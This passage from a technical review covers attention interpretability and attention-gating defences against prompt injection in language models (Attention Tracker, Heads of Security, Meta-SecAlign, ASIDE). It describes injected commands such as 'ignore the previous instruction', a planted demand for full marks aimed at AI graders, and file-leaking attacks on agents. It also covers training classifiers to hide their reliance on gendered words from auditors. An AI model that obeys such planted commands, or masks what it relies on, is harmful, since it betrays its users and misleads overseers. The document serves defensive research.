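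The attention weight multiplies everything in the brackets, which helps explain why attention and gradients agree fairly well in very simple models. But the bracketed term depends on w and the values, which attention maps don't show. If the final layer cancels a token's value, that token contributes nothing to the output, whatever its weight. Attention weights also can't be negative, so they don't distinguish a word that supported the prediction from one that counted against it. The proof covers one layer without the feed-forward parts of a real transformer. Later layers could also cancel or reverse a token's contribution, so the sceptics' point is unlikely to weaken with depth.

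A separate problem is that long texts have many sets of weights with exactly the same effect. Suppose three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give an output of 2.0, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved the general version. To leave a head's output unchanged, new weights have to satisfy one equation for each number in the value vector, plus one more to make them sum to 1. With n tokens and value vectors of length d, that leaves at least

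n − d − 1

independent directions in which the weights can move with no effect. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 1,000 tokens would leave at least 935. Every softmax weight is above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions still gives a valid set of weights.

Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the weights that can't affect the output, and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT, it matched the raw weights perfectly on texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged from them as texts got longer. The raw weights peak on the separator tokens in the middle layers, but this peak disappeared in effective attention, which fits what Kobayashi and colleagues found with a different method. But effective attention can include negative numbers, so it no longer consists of shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a version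 in which the weights are again unique and remain proper shares.

Defenders of attention can say that most of those alternative weights are irrelevant because the head would never compute them. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts only alternatives that the head's own queries and keys could produce. This restriction is reasonable for explaining an unedited model, but it does not address attention edits, which can impose weights that the head would never have produced.

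### Low attention does not mean low reliance

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can train a classifier to use information while giving it almost no attention. Their classifiers read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a physician or a surgeon. Most surgeons in the data were men, and Pruthi and colleagues strengthened the imbalance so that the classifiers would rely on words such as "she" and "Mr". They then added a penalty to the training objective:

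−λ log(1 − s)

where s is the share of attention on the gendered words and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty is zero when s is zero and grows without limit as s approaches 1.

Penalising an LSTM classifier for attending to gendered words cut their share of attention from 50.3% to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. An LSTM without access to those words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model must still have been using them. Results for BERT were similar. Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students the LSTM's predictions with the attended words highlighted. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of predictions when they saw the original attention, but 0% when they saw the penalised model's attention. They rated the penalised model's explanations nearly as trustworthy as the originals, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale.

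This took deliberate training, so it is not evidence that attention maps hide what ordinary models use. But an auditor can't accept a map that shows little attention to gendered words as proof that a model does not use gender. An edit meant to reduce bias by taking attention away from those words will always reduce the attention shown on the map, so its effect on behaviour needs a separate test.

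In a further experiment, Pruthi and colleagues edited the attention weights of classifiers trained to identify a person's gender from a biography. The labels depended only on pronouns, and the edit set the attention on those pronouns to exactly zero. The accuracy of a model that did not mix information between words fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The LSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because it had already copied the information into the vectors of neighbouring words before the attention layer used them.

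Transformers mix information between tokens too. Brunner and colleagues found strong mixing in BERT, although a token usually remained the largest single contributor to its own vector. If an edit masks a planted command only in the later layers, or only in some heads, other tokens may already hold part of its content. Masking the command in every head from the first layer onwards would prevent this, but that requires knowing in advance which text to distrust.

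### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed what Jain and Wallace had concluded from the alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text. The search could adjust the weight on every word of a typical 179-word film review, while the output was a single number, so its success is not surprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second doesn't refute the first.

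They proposed four tests of their own. The simplest replaced learned attention with equal weights on every word and retrained the model. On a news-sorting task, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. A task that hardly needs attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything, so they dropped the two news datasets from the later tests. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention contributed there.

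Next, they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the starting point alone changes the attention weights. The weights varied surprisingly little on SST but a lot on records of patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less impressive.

The third test used frozen attention weights from a trained LSTM to guide a simple model that processes each word on its own. Arbitrary weights should not help another model. The fourth trained a complete new LSTM to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible, so one set of parameters had to produce the alternative weights for every text. The table gives the simple model's F1 scores with weights from each source. IMDb contains longer film reviews, and the anaemia task, like the diabetes one, uses hospital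 records.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. With the alternative weights, it performed much worse on three of the four datasets. So ordinary training does put useful information about words into attention weights, and they are not arbitrary.

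This falls short of showing that the weights are faithful. Weights can be a good guide to which words matter for the task in general without showing which words a particular LSTM used for a particular prediction. The fourth test also partly supports the sceptics. Wiegreffe and Pinter found complete models with very different attention and equally good predictions on all four datasets, although the differences were less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's search. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to a person, but that anyone looking for the one true account of a model's decision should hesitate. The two sides were therefore closer than their papers' titles suggest on whether attention weights reliably show why a model acts, which is the question that matters for safety.

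### When changing the weights changes the output

Wiegreffe and Pinter faulted Jain and Wallace for imposing attention weights that the model had not computed, but an attention edit does the same thing. The shuffling experiment is therefore quite a direct test of editing, even if it is open to criticism as a test of explanation, and in many texts shuffling the weights had almost no effect on the model's output.

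An example with two tokens shows why an edit may or may not work. Suppose a head gives the tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and an edit swaps the weights.

| Values of the two tokens | Output before | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2 | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2 |
| 2 and −2 | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.6 |

Swapping the weights reverses the output when the values are opposite, but when the values are equal, no choice of weights would change the output. The attention map is identical in both rows, so nobody could tell from it which edit would work.

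The same holds for a boost of any size in a real head. A boost leaves the proportions among the chosen tokens unchanged, and likewise among the others, so the average value within each group stays the same. If the chosen tokens' share goes from p to p′, the head's output changes by

(p′ − p) × (average value of the chosen tokens − average value of the others)

where both averages use the attention weights. An attention map gives p, and the strength of the edit then determines p′. The map contains nothing about the second factor. When the instruction and the rest of the text supply similar values, even a very large boost is wasted on that head. The formula is exact for one head, and later layers can still amplify or undo the change.

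Real classifiers behave much like the first row of the table. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) pointed out that in Jain and Wallace's LSTM design, the score behind each prediction is a weighted average of the scores the model would give if all the attention were on one word. They calculated these one-word predictions and found that in an ordinary LSTM, nearly every word of a confidently classified sentence could give the same answer, including words with no bearing on sentiment. The LSTM had spread the information behind its answer across the whole sentence, so the answer depended little on which words received attention.

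They then changed the training to keep each word's vector close to its original input, which they call tying. The table shows the average probability that single words gave to the correct class, where 0.5 means undecided, and how many F1 points (out of 100) each model lost when they shuffled its attention weights.

| Dataset | Ordinary: one-word probability | Ordinary: loss from shuffling | Tied: one-word probability | Tied: loss from shuffling |
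|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.887 | 3.9 | 0.615 | 14.6 |
| SST | 0.712 | 5.0 | 0.586 | 18.0 |
| IMDb | 0.625 | 13.4 | 0.533 | 43.3 |
| Anaemia | 0.568 | 22.4 | 0.531 | 27.6 |

Before any shuffling, the tied models scored within about 1.2 points of the ordinary ones. But single words now mostly gave no clear indication of the answer, so it mattered much more which words received the attention. The ordinary models follow the same pattern across datasets: the less clearly individual words indicated the answer, the more shuffling lowered the score. Scores fell considerably on the longer texts, so the finding that shuffling weights hardly matters does not hold generally. In a preliminary test, adding LSTM layers made ordinary models even less sensitive to shuffling, with the loss on SST dropping from 5.0 points with one layer to 0.7 with three. These figures don't transfer directly to language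 models, because a transformer uses attention in every layer and not only at the end.

None of this requires attention weights to explain the model's behaviour. In the second row of the two-token example, the values and their signs cannot be worked out from the weights of 0.9 and 0.1, yet swapping the weights reverses the output. The same thing probably happens when an operator wants English and a user wants French. The two instructions supply very different information, so moving attention between them has a large effect, which fits the gains Zeng and colleagues measured. But when Guardieiro and colleagues boosted an instruction against toxic text, it made no difference. That result is also consistent with the formula, though they did not measure the values, and the toxic continuations may have had a cause outside attention.

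The sceptics' evidence therefore undermines the argument that an edit must address the cause of a problem because the attention map looked wrong before and looks right afterwards, but it doesn't show that attention edits fail.

### Attention maps as a guide to what to edit

Some editing methods hardly depend on interpreting attention maps. PASTA's developers chose heads by editing each one and measuring the effect on the task, and InstABoost's developers chose the strength of the boost by its score on held-out examples. Such methods can work even if nobody understands what the chosen heads do. SpotLight is more vulnerable to misleading maps because it uses the instruction's share of attention in each head to determine where to intervene, and it makes its largest changes where that share is lowest. A low share may mean that the head has neglected the instruction, or that the head does something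 unrelated to it. People who inspect a failure, see high attention on the wrong text and edit the weights accordingly are even more vulnerable. Two studies from 2026 tested this kind of interpretation.

In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) examined language models that grade students' answers, where a student may plant a command asking for full marks. In a small case study with Alibaba's open model Qwen3-4B, they added three defence instructions and measured how much attention each instruction and the planted command received.

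| Defence instruction | Attention to the defence | Reduction in attention to the planted command |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary stated before the student's answer | 0.073 | 54.5% |
| Warning after the answer | 0.071 | about 28% |
| Constraint on the final grade, after the answer | about 0.090 | about 32% |

The defence that received the most attention suppressed the planted command much less effectively than the boundary did, which suggests that defences don't work simply by competing for attention. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to position and framing. The causal mask makes this credible, because tokens in the student's answer can draw only on warnings that come before them. Boosting attention to a later warning therefore can't change how the model encodes the planted command, as an earlier warning can.

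The evidence is thin because the case study tested three instructions on one small model and averaged attention over every layer and head. It also measured suppression by attention to the planted command rather than by the grade the model gave. Low attention to the command doesn't prove that the command lost its influence, so a sceptic shouldn't rely too heavily on the study.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) reports a larger test that also measures behaviour. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another open model from Alibaba, 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the most natural answer. For example, the model might be asked for the capital of France but told not to say "Paris". Its most likely response broke the rule on 624 of the questions. Rana then compared the model's attention to the forbidden word in the instruction with its attention to "Do not" when it chose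 the first word of its response.

The forbidden word received more attention than "Do not" in 89.6% of the failures, but also in 92.6% of the cases where the model obeyed. The pattern was useless for predicting failure, since the failure rate was about 24% among questions that showed it and 25% overall. Yet someone who looked only at the failures might conclude that the fix was to boost "Do not" and suppress the forbidden word. The first version of Rana's paper classified failures without checking how often the same signs occurred in successes, and the corrected version added that comparison. Studying only failures can lead to the same mistake with any attention map.

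The difference between obeying and disobeying lay mostly outside the attention weights. On questions where the model was strongly inclined towards the forbidden word, Rana calculated how much each part of the last layer raised or lowered that word's score. The feed-forward part raised it by 12.4 when the model disobeyed and 9.7 when it obeyed. The attention part lowered it by 0.8 and 1.2 respectively. The attention weights on the instruction were almost the same in both groups, so the heads differed more in the information they passed on than in how much they attended to the instruction. However, Rana averaged the weights over all heads, which could have hidden differences in a few important ones.

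At the point where the model chooses its answer, Rana also replaced one layer's attention output with the output from a run without the instruction. This changed the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.10, while replacing the whole running total after a layer changed it by up to 0.38. Editing attention in a single late layer would probably do little here, though an edit covering many layers and positions might do more. Rana did not try to boost "Do not", so that might still help, but the attention map gives no reason to expect it. The model's output was a better guide, because the instruction had raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures and only 13% of successes. To establish which heads matter, researchers have to intervene on the heads themselves, for example by ablating them.

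## The middle view: a trained limit on attention to untrusted text

The sceptics' evidence shows that attention maps are a poor guide to what to edit, so the middle view doesn't use them to choose the edit. Instead, training on good and bad answers sets the edit, and tests of the model's behaviour determine whether to keep it. The middle view also limits attention edits to routing faults, where the model can do the right task but follows instructions in the wrong text. Something outside the model also has to mark which text is untrusted.

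Prompt injection often meets both conditions. An assistant that obeys a command hidden in a web page can usually still summarise the page, and the software that fetched the page can identify where the text came from. A toxic sentence or an invented fact usually has no such source to mark.

### Heads that turn towards an injected command

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that injection involves routing. It measured how much attention each head gave to the original instruction just before the model wrote its first word. When the data contained an injected command, this share fell sharply in some heads and much of the attention went to the command instead, which the paper calls the distraction effect. Attacks that succeeded more often drew more attention away from the instruction.

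To find the affected heads, they used 30 harmless sentences written by GPT-4, then added a command to ignore the previous instruction to each one. They selected a head if

μ(clean) − kσ(clean) > μ(attack) + kσ(attack)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the instruction, and k is 4. Only 0.3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B passed, or about three out of 1,024. Attention Tracker averages the attention that these heads give to the instruction and raises an alarm when the average is low.

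Hung and colleagues scored the detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random clean input. Guessing gives 0.5. On two sets of short, single-turn prompts, Attention Tracker scored between 0.97 and 1.00 with five models of up to 9 billion parameters. But they only observed attention, so the shift could be a result of the model adopting the injected task rather than its cause. In *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) also used attention without editing it, to locate and delete injected text.

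The distraction effect is less regular in agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email and web browsers. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, retested Attention Tracker and found an average AUROC of 0.97 on single-turn prompts but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. In Qwen2-1.5B, the one model whose heads they examined in detail, 42% of heads gave the user's request a larger share of attention when an attack was present, the reverse of the distraction effect. A classifier that weighted every head separately and was trained on AgentDojo reached an AUROC of 0.94.

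Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo cases, so these figures are imprecise. Still, they suggest that different heads need different edits, which is a reason to learn each head's edit through training.

### One gate for each head and pair of channels

Heads of Security, the method of Shilov and colleagues, starts by assigning every token to one of three channels. The trusted channel holds the operator's and user's messages and the model's own output. The untrusted channel holds text that tools return, such as web pages and emails. The template channel holds the markers that chat software puts around messages, including the first token, which usually acts as an attention sink. The surrounding software assigns the channels, so the model doesn't have to infer them.

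Each head has a trained number g for every pair of channels, one for the token that is attending and one for the token it attends to. If c(i) is the channel of token i, the edited logit is

s′(i, j) = s(i, j) + log σ(g(c(i), c(j)))

with σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)). The value σ(g) is the gate, and it always lies between 0 and 1. It works like InstABoost's multiplier, except that it can only reduce a weight before rescaling. Only the ratios between gates matter, so a head can still boost trusted text by closing its gate on everything else.

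In the earlier four-part example, a head gave 0.10 of its attention to the instruction, 0.50 to the question, 0.30 to the document and 0.10 to the first token. Suppose its gates are almost 1 for trusted text, 0.1 for untrusted text and 0.9 for template tokens such as the first token. The weights become 0.10, 0.50, 0.03 and 0.09, which add up to 0.72. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.14, 0.69, 0.04 and 0.13. The document has lost most of its influence on this head, but another head can keep its gate for untrusted text near 1 and continue attending to the document.

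The gates also depend on which token is attending. A head can restrict what trusted tokens take from a web page while letting the page's own tokens attend to one another as usual, which the model needs to understand the page. Each head has one number for each of the nine ordered pairs of the three channels, so Llama-3.3-70B, with 80 layers of 64 heads, needs 80 × 64 × 9 = 46,080 numbers. Shilov and colleagues leave its 70 billion original parameters unchanged.

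If every token in a text belongs to the same channel, every logit gets the same bias, which cancels in the softmax. The model then processes the text exactly as before, whatever the gates' trained values. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this. But even a fully trusted conversation contains template tokens, so it spans two channels and the gates can still change how the model processes it.

A further exception applies to GPT-OSS-20B, where each attention head has a built-in sink, an extra logit with no token behind it. The model discards whatever share of attention the sink receives. Shilov and colleagues gave the sink its own gate, which starts out equal to the other gates but may differ from them after training. If it does, even single-channel text can give a different result. The evidence that both models keep their ordinary abilities therefore has to come from testing.

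### Training the gates

Heads of Security takes its training method from *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), which improves an earlier fine-tuning defence called SecAlign. In one example from *Meta-SecAlign*, the user asks for a recipe for a given dish, and the untrusted text contains "Omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer is about yoga.

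Training uses direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss to be minimised is

−log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the original model, and β is 0.1 in Heads of Security. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the original did. Every g starts at 1, so every gate starts at 0.73. Equal gates cancel, so they have no effect until training makes them differ. Nobody has to identify beforehand which heads follow instructions.

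Meta-SecAlign trains an add-on for the same Llama model with 349 million parameters, enough that the model can learn shortcuts. Chen and colleagues found that SecAlign had always put the injected command at the end of the data, and that models trained this way learned to ignore the last instruction, even when it was the user's. When the researchers moved about half of the injected commands to the beginning, Llama-3.3-70B's completion rate on AgentDojo rose from 15.5% to 84.5%.

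Shilov and colleagues also compare their gates with *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), a defence that changes the vectors tokens start with. *ASIDE* splits the starting vector of each data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors. Zverev and colleagues then fine-tune the model on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. On one single-turn benchmark, this cut the average success rate of injected commands from 14.7% to 4.9%. Like the other two methods, *ASIDE* depends on outside software to label the text.

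### Effects on general ability

Shilov and colleagues tested whether each defence lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, with all prompt content marked as trusted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with no worked examples in the prompt and with five.

| Model and prompt | No defence | Heads of Security | Meta-SecAlign | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no examples | 72.0 | 72.3 | 71.6 | 71.7 |
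| GPT-OSS-20B, five examples | 68.3 | 67.2 | 59.4 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no examples | 67.8 | 67.9 | 68.6 | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B, five examples | 56.3 | 54.8 | 16.1 | not tested |

The gates lowered the score by at most 1.5 points. Meta-SecAlign's score on Llama collapsed largely because the model answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question. Chen and colleagues had found almost no loss on this exam, but they put each example in a separate turn of the conversation. When Shilov and colleagues did the same, Meta-SecAlign's score recovered to 54.0%.

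Meta-SecAlign also had trouble in longer conversations. Shilov and colleagues wrote 100 conversations with three unrelated tasks each and added untrusted text to one of the three turns. Llama with the gates completed about as many tasks as the unedited model, which completed 97% to 100%. Meta-SecAlign completed only 43% of second tasks when the untrusted text was in that turn. In one conversation, after a question about Thai food, it was asked how to make chocolate chip cookies and gave a recipe for pad thai. The user then asked what could go wrong if someone gave a cookie to a mouse, and it replied "Now, let's get back to cooking".

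Shilov and colleagues argue that the gates avoid such habits because they can only redistribute attention between channels, which leaves little room to learn quirks of the training data. This explanation is plausible, since both methods used the same single-turn training examples. The researchers also accept that more varied examples might fix Meta-SecAlign's failures, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning necessarily causes them.

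### Fixed attacks on agents

Shilov and colleagues used fixed attacks in their main security tests. Besides AgentDojo, they used AgentDyn, which has longer tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life; WASP, which tests web browsing; and LLMail-Inject, which contains attacks that people wrote for a public contest against an email assistant. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.3-70B. "Completed" is the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, which LLMail-Inject does not measure.

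| Benchmark | Attack success: no defence | Heads of Security | Meta-SecAlign | Completed: no defence | Heads of Security | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 23.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 67.0 |
| AgentDyn | 18.5 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 33.7 | 18.3 | 41.7 |
| WASP | 7.6 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 66.5 | 62.2 | 62.7 |
| LLMail-Inject | 2.1 | 0.0 | 12.7 | – | – | – |

The AgentDojo result is the best evidence for the middle view so far, because gates trained on short prompts about topics such as recipes also protected an agent using tools. Attention Tracker did not transfer this way. One likely reason is that a detector has to distinguish a poisoned page from a clean one, while the gates apply the same limit to both.

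ASIDE did badly on agent tasks. Even with no attack, GPT-OSS-20B with ASIDE completed only 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks, and in 79 of the 95 it got no output from any tool. Zverev and colleagues had tested ASIDE on single-turn prompts, and adapting it to a reasoning model took several attempts. Three of its developers also worked on Heads of Security, so hostility to ASIDE is unlikely to explain the result.

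The gates reduced performance most clearly on AgentDyn, where Llama completed 18.3% of tasks with them and 33.7% without. Each of the 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. Shilov and colleagues labelled all tool output as untrusted, including helpful instructions, so the gates probably caused the drop by limiting attention to those instructions, which training had rewarded.

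Meta-SecAlign was trained on the same kind of examples, yet it completed more AgentDyn tasks than the undefended model. This may not mean that it handles helpful instructions better. On AgentDojo, Chen and colleagues found that their training also stopped Llama from failing to call tools or calling them repeatedly, though they could not establish why. A similar improvement on AgentDyn could hide tasks lost because the model ignored helpful instructions.

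The loss in task completion also depends on how far training moves the gates. Shilov and colleagues trained four versions for GPT-OSS-20B at different learning rates. On AgentDyn, the mildest version completed 55.0% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 58.3% for the undefended model. It cut attack success from 38.2% to 8.9%. The strictest version cut attack success to 0.9% but completed only 41.7% of tasks. An operator can choose between these versions, but none gives the best security without reducing task completion.

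Completion rates from different papers are not comparable. For the same undefended Llama model on AgentDyn, Li and colleagues report 10%, while Shilov and colleagues report 33.7%. In their own tests, other defences lowered completion rates far more than the gates did. A filter that screens tool output for injections reduced GPT-4o's rate from 53% to zero.

### Two groups of heads

To see what the gates had learned, Shilov and colleagues calculated, for each head,

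Δ = log σ(g(trusted, trusted)) − log σ(g(trusted, untrusted))

A positive Δ means that trusted tokens now give relatively less attention to untrusted text, and a negative Δ means they give it relatively more. Most heads in both models had a positive Δ. Shilov and colleagues call these red heads and the minority with a negative Δ blue heads, after the colours in their plot. In Llama, the largest shifts were mainly between layers 15 and 40, with another group near the end.

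They suspected that the blue heads help the model notice injections, and tested this by switching off the gates in one group at a time. In the test, GPT-OSS-20B had to summarise emails from LLMail-Inject and flag any suspicious instructions.

| Gates in use | Sent the attacker's email | Flagged the injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Red heads only | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Blue heads only | 0.32% | 28.20% |
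| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

The blue gates alone made the model flag injections about two and a half times as often, which supports the hypothesis. But these results don't establish that it would be best to keep only the blue gates. The model sent the attacker's email as rarely with the blue gates alone as with the red ones, but even the unedited model almost never sent it, so this test can't show whether the blue gates would stop attacks that usually work. Training had also adjusted both groups together, so neither was trained to work alone.

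With all the gates on, flagging fell from 11.0% to 3.1%, so an operator who wants to know about attacks would lose most of the model's warnings. Defences that don't edit attention can have the same problem. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026), which introduced the test, found that Llama-3.3-70B flagged 89.8% of injections and Meta-SecAlign only 54.6%. The gates and Meta-SecAlign both train a model to disregard instructions in data, and this seems to make it less likely to report them.

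### A single limit for every head

In an appendix, Shilov and colleagues tested whether the gates need to be learned. They replaced them with one untrained number u for untrusted text, the same in every head and layer, and set all other values of g to zero. This multiplies the attention weight of untrusted text by 2σ(u) relative to everything else, before rescaling. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-20B under attack, with one of the learned versions for comparison.

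| Limit on untrusted text | Relative weight | AgentDojo: completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 53.6% | 23.8% | 47.3% | 38.2% |
| Uniform, u = −2 | 0.24 | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| Uniform, u = −3 | 0.09 | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| Uniform, u = −4 | 0.04 | 22.6% | under 0.4% | 2.7% | under 0.4% |
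| Learned gates | varies | 61.8% | 1.7% | 45.9% | 3.9% |

A uniform limit of u = −2 halved attack success on AgentDojo, and the agent completed more of its real tasks, presumably because fewer attacks interrupted them. Since only attention changed, this is direct evidence that attention to untrusted text helps injections succeed. Attention Tracker could not establish this because it only observed attention. But a uniform limit strong enough to stop nearly all attacks also stopped the agent from using its sources. The learned gates achieved similar security with much less damage.

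Shilov and colleagues conclude that differences between heads are important. Their comparison doesn't quite isolate those differences, because the uniform limit also ignores which token is attending. It reduces the attention that a web page's tokens give to one another, which may make the page harder to understand, while learned gates can leave that attention unchanged. A fairer comparison would apply the uniform limit only when trusted tokens are attending.

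### Confusion about who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer a rival account in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They argue that an injected command works because the model internally represents it as something the user said. In their view, the model identifies who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds, and much less by the markers that chat software puts around it.

To measure this, Ye and colleagues put identical passages of web text inside the markers for different roles, such as user and tool, and trained linear classifiers to recognise the role from the model's internal vectors. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could only learn the effect of the markers. The team then marked real user messages as tool output. In four models, the classifiers still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user, and at most a 20% probability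 of coming from a tool.

This probability, called Userness, also predicted which attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a private file, the command stayed the same while the text around it varied. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the highest.

If this account is right, misplaced attention may be a symptom of the model misclassifying injected text as the user's. A head that attends to the user's instructions could work properly and still attend to an injected command, because a command that resembles a user's message has a similar key. Limiting attention would then block the effects of the misclassification in each head without correcting it.

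Shilov and colleagues applied the same classifiers to GPT-OSS-20B with and without their gates. With the gates, the classifiers recognised tool output more accurately, and injected commands on AgentDojo had lower Userness. This suggests the two accounts are partly compatible. Changing what a token attends to in one layer changes its vector in the next, which may also change the role the model assigns to it.

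However, part of the improvement may come from how the classifiers were trained. In the gated model, tool text was already in the untrusted channel during that training, so the gates treated it differently from user text. A classifier could learn to recognise this difference whether or not the model uses it to decide whom to obey. The drop in Userness suggests, but doesn't establish, that the gates work by correcting role confusion.

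### Where a fixed boundary fails

Shilov and colleagues say that Heads of Security doesn't decide which sources to trust or what the user has authorised, so someone else has to set the boundary it enforces. The method suits text that the model should only read, such as an article to summarise. But an agent installing a software package has to follow the package's instructions, and strict separation would interfere with that.

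More detailed labels might help in some cases. For WASP, Shilov and colleagues labelled the fixed parts of a web page, such as buttons, as trusted and anything users could have written as untrusted. This requires software that can tell the two apart, and it doesn't help when a single document contains both useful and malicious instructions.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think the problem goes deeper, because an attack need not contain an instruction. In one of their examples, an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The agent should pay only if this is true. A defence that accepts such claims lets an attacker invent an approval, but blocking them would block genuine approvals too. They argue informally that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind without refusing some legitimate requests.

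In one test, the user asked only for a summary of emails that claimed the assistant had permission to reply. Meta-SecAlign sent a reply 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the undefended Llama model. The test did not include attention gates, but gates trained on the same examples as Meta-SecAlign would also have had no practice in checking whether a claim of authority is true.

The channel labels create another weakness because the model's own output is labelled trusted. If the model copies a command from a web page into its notes, the gates still limit attention to the original but not to the copy.

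Finally, like other attention edits, the gates can't work directly on linear attention, and they still have to withstand attacks trained against them.

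## What removing attention links and heads shows about causes

An ablation removes or replaces part of a model while it runs. If the output changes, then the output depended on that part, which an attention map alone can't establish. But people who say that a head causes a behaviour may mean any of three things. They may mean only that changing the head changes the behaviour. They may mean that the head is necessary, so that the behaviour fails without it even after the rest of the model has responded to its removal. Or they may mean that an edit to the head is selective, changing this behaviour and no other.

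To work as a safety fix, removing a head has to reduce the unsafe behaviour, leave no other heads that produce it, and preserve the model's useful abilities. An edit often meets one of these conditions but not the others. Suppose that removing a head makes a model obey fewer planted commands. The head clearly affects obedience, but other heads may still carry some of the commands, and the model may also have become worse at reading documents. Most ablation experiments test only the first condition.

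### Ways to remove a part

| Method | What the experimenter does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attention knockout | Blocks attention from one set of tokens to another | Whether information that matters passes directly between them |
| Zero ablation | Replaces a head's output with zeros | Whether the behaviour survives without anything from the head |
| Mean ablation | Substitutes the head's average output over many texts | Whether the behaviour needs the part of the output that varies with the text |
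| Resample ablation | Substitutes the head's output on a different text | Whether the behaviour needs information from this particular text |
| Learned gating | Trains a number between 0 and 1 that scales each head's output | Which combinations of heads are enough for a task |

Attention knockout is the masking operation from the four-part example, usually applied to every head in several neighbouring layers. It blocks attention from one token to another but leaves the heads otherwise working. The next three methods replace everything a head contributes, so they can't show whether the head attends to the wrong token or copies the wrong information.

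A head's output on a text x can be written as μ + δ(x), where μ is the head's average output over a reference set and δ(x) is the deviation for that text. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). If later layers rely on μ as a constant background, zero ablation can do a lot of damage even when the head gives them no information about the text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, therefore treats a large effect from zero ablation only as evidence that removing the head completely impairs the model.

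### How attention delivers a fact

Attention knockout comes from work on how models recall facts. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly and a similar number for GPT-J. The model predicts the answer at the last token, so information about the subject, "Beats Music", has to reach that token through attention.

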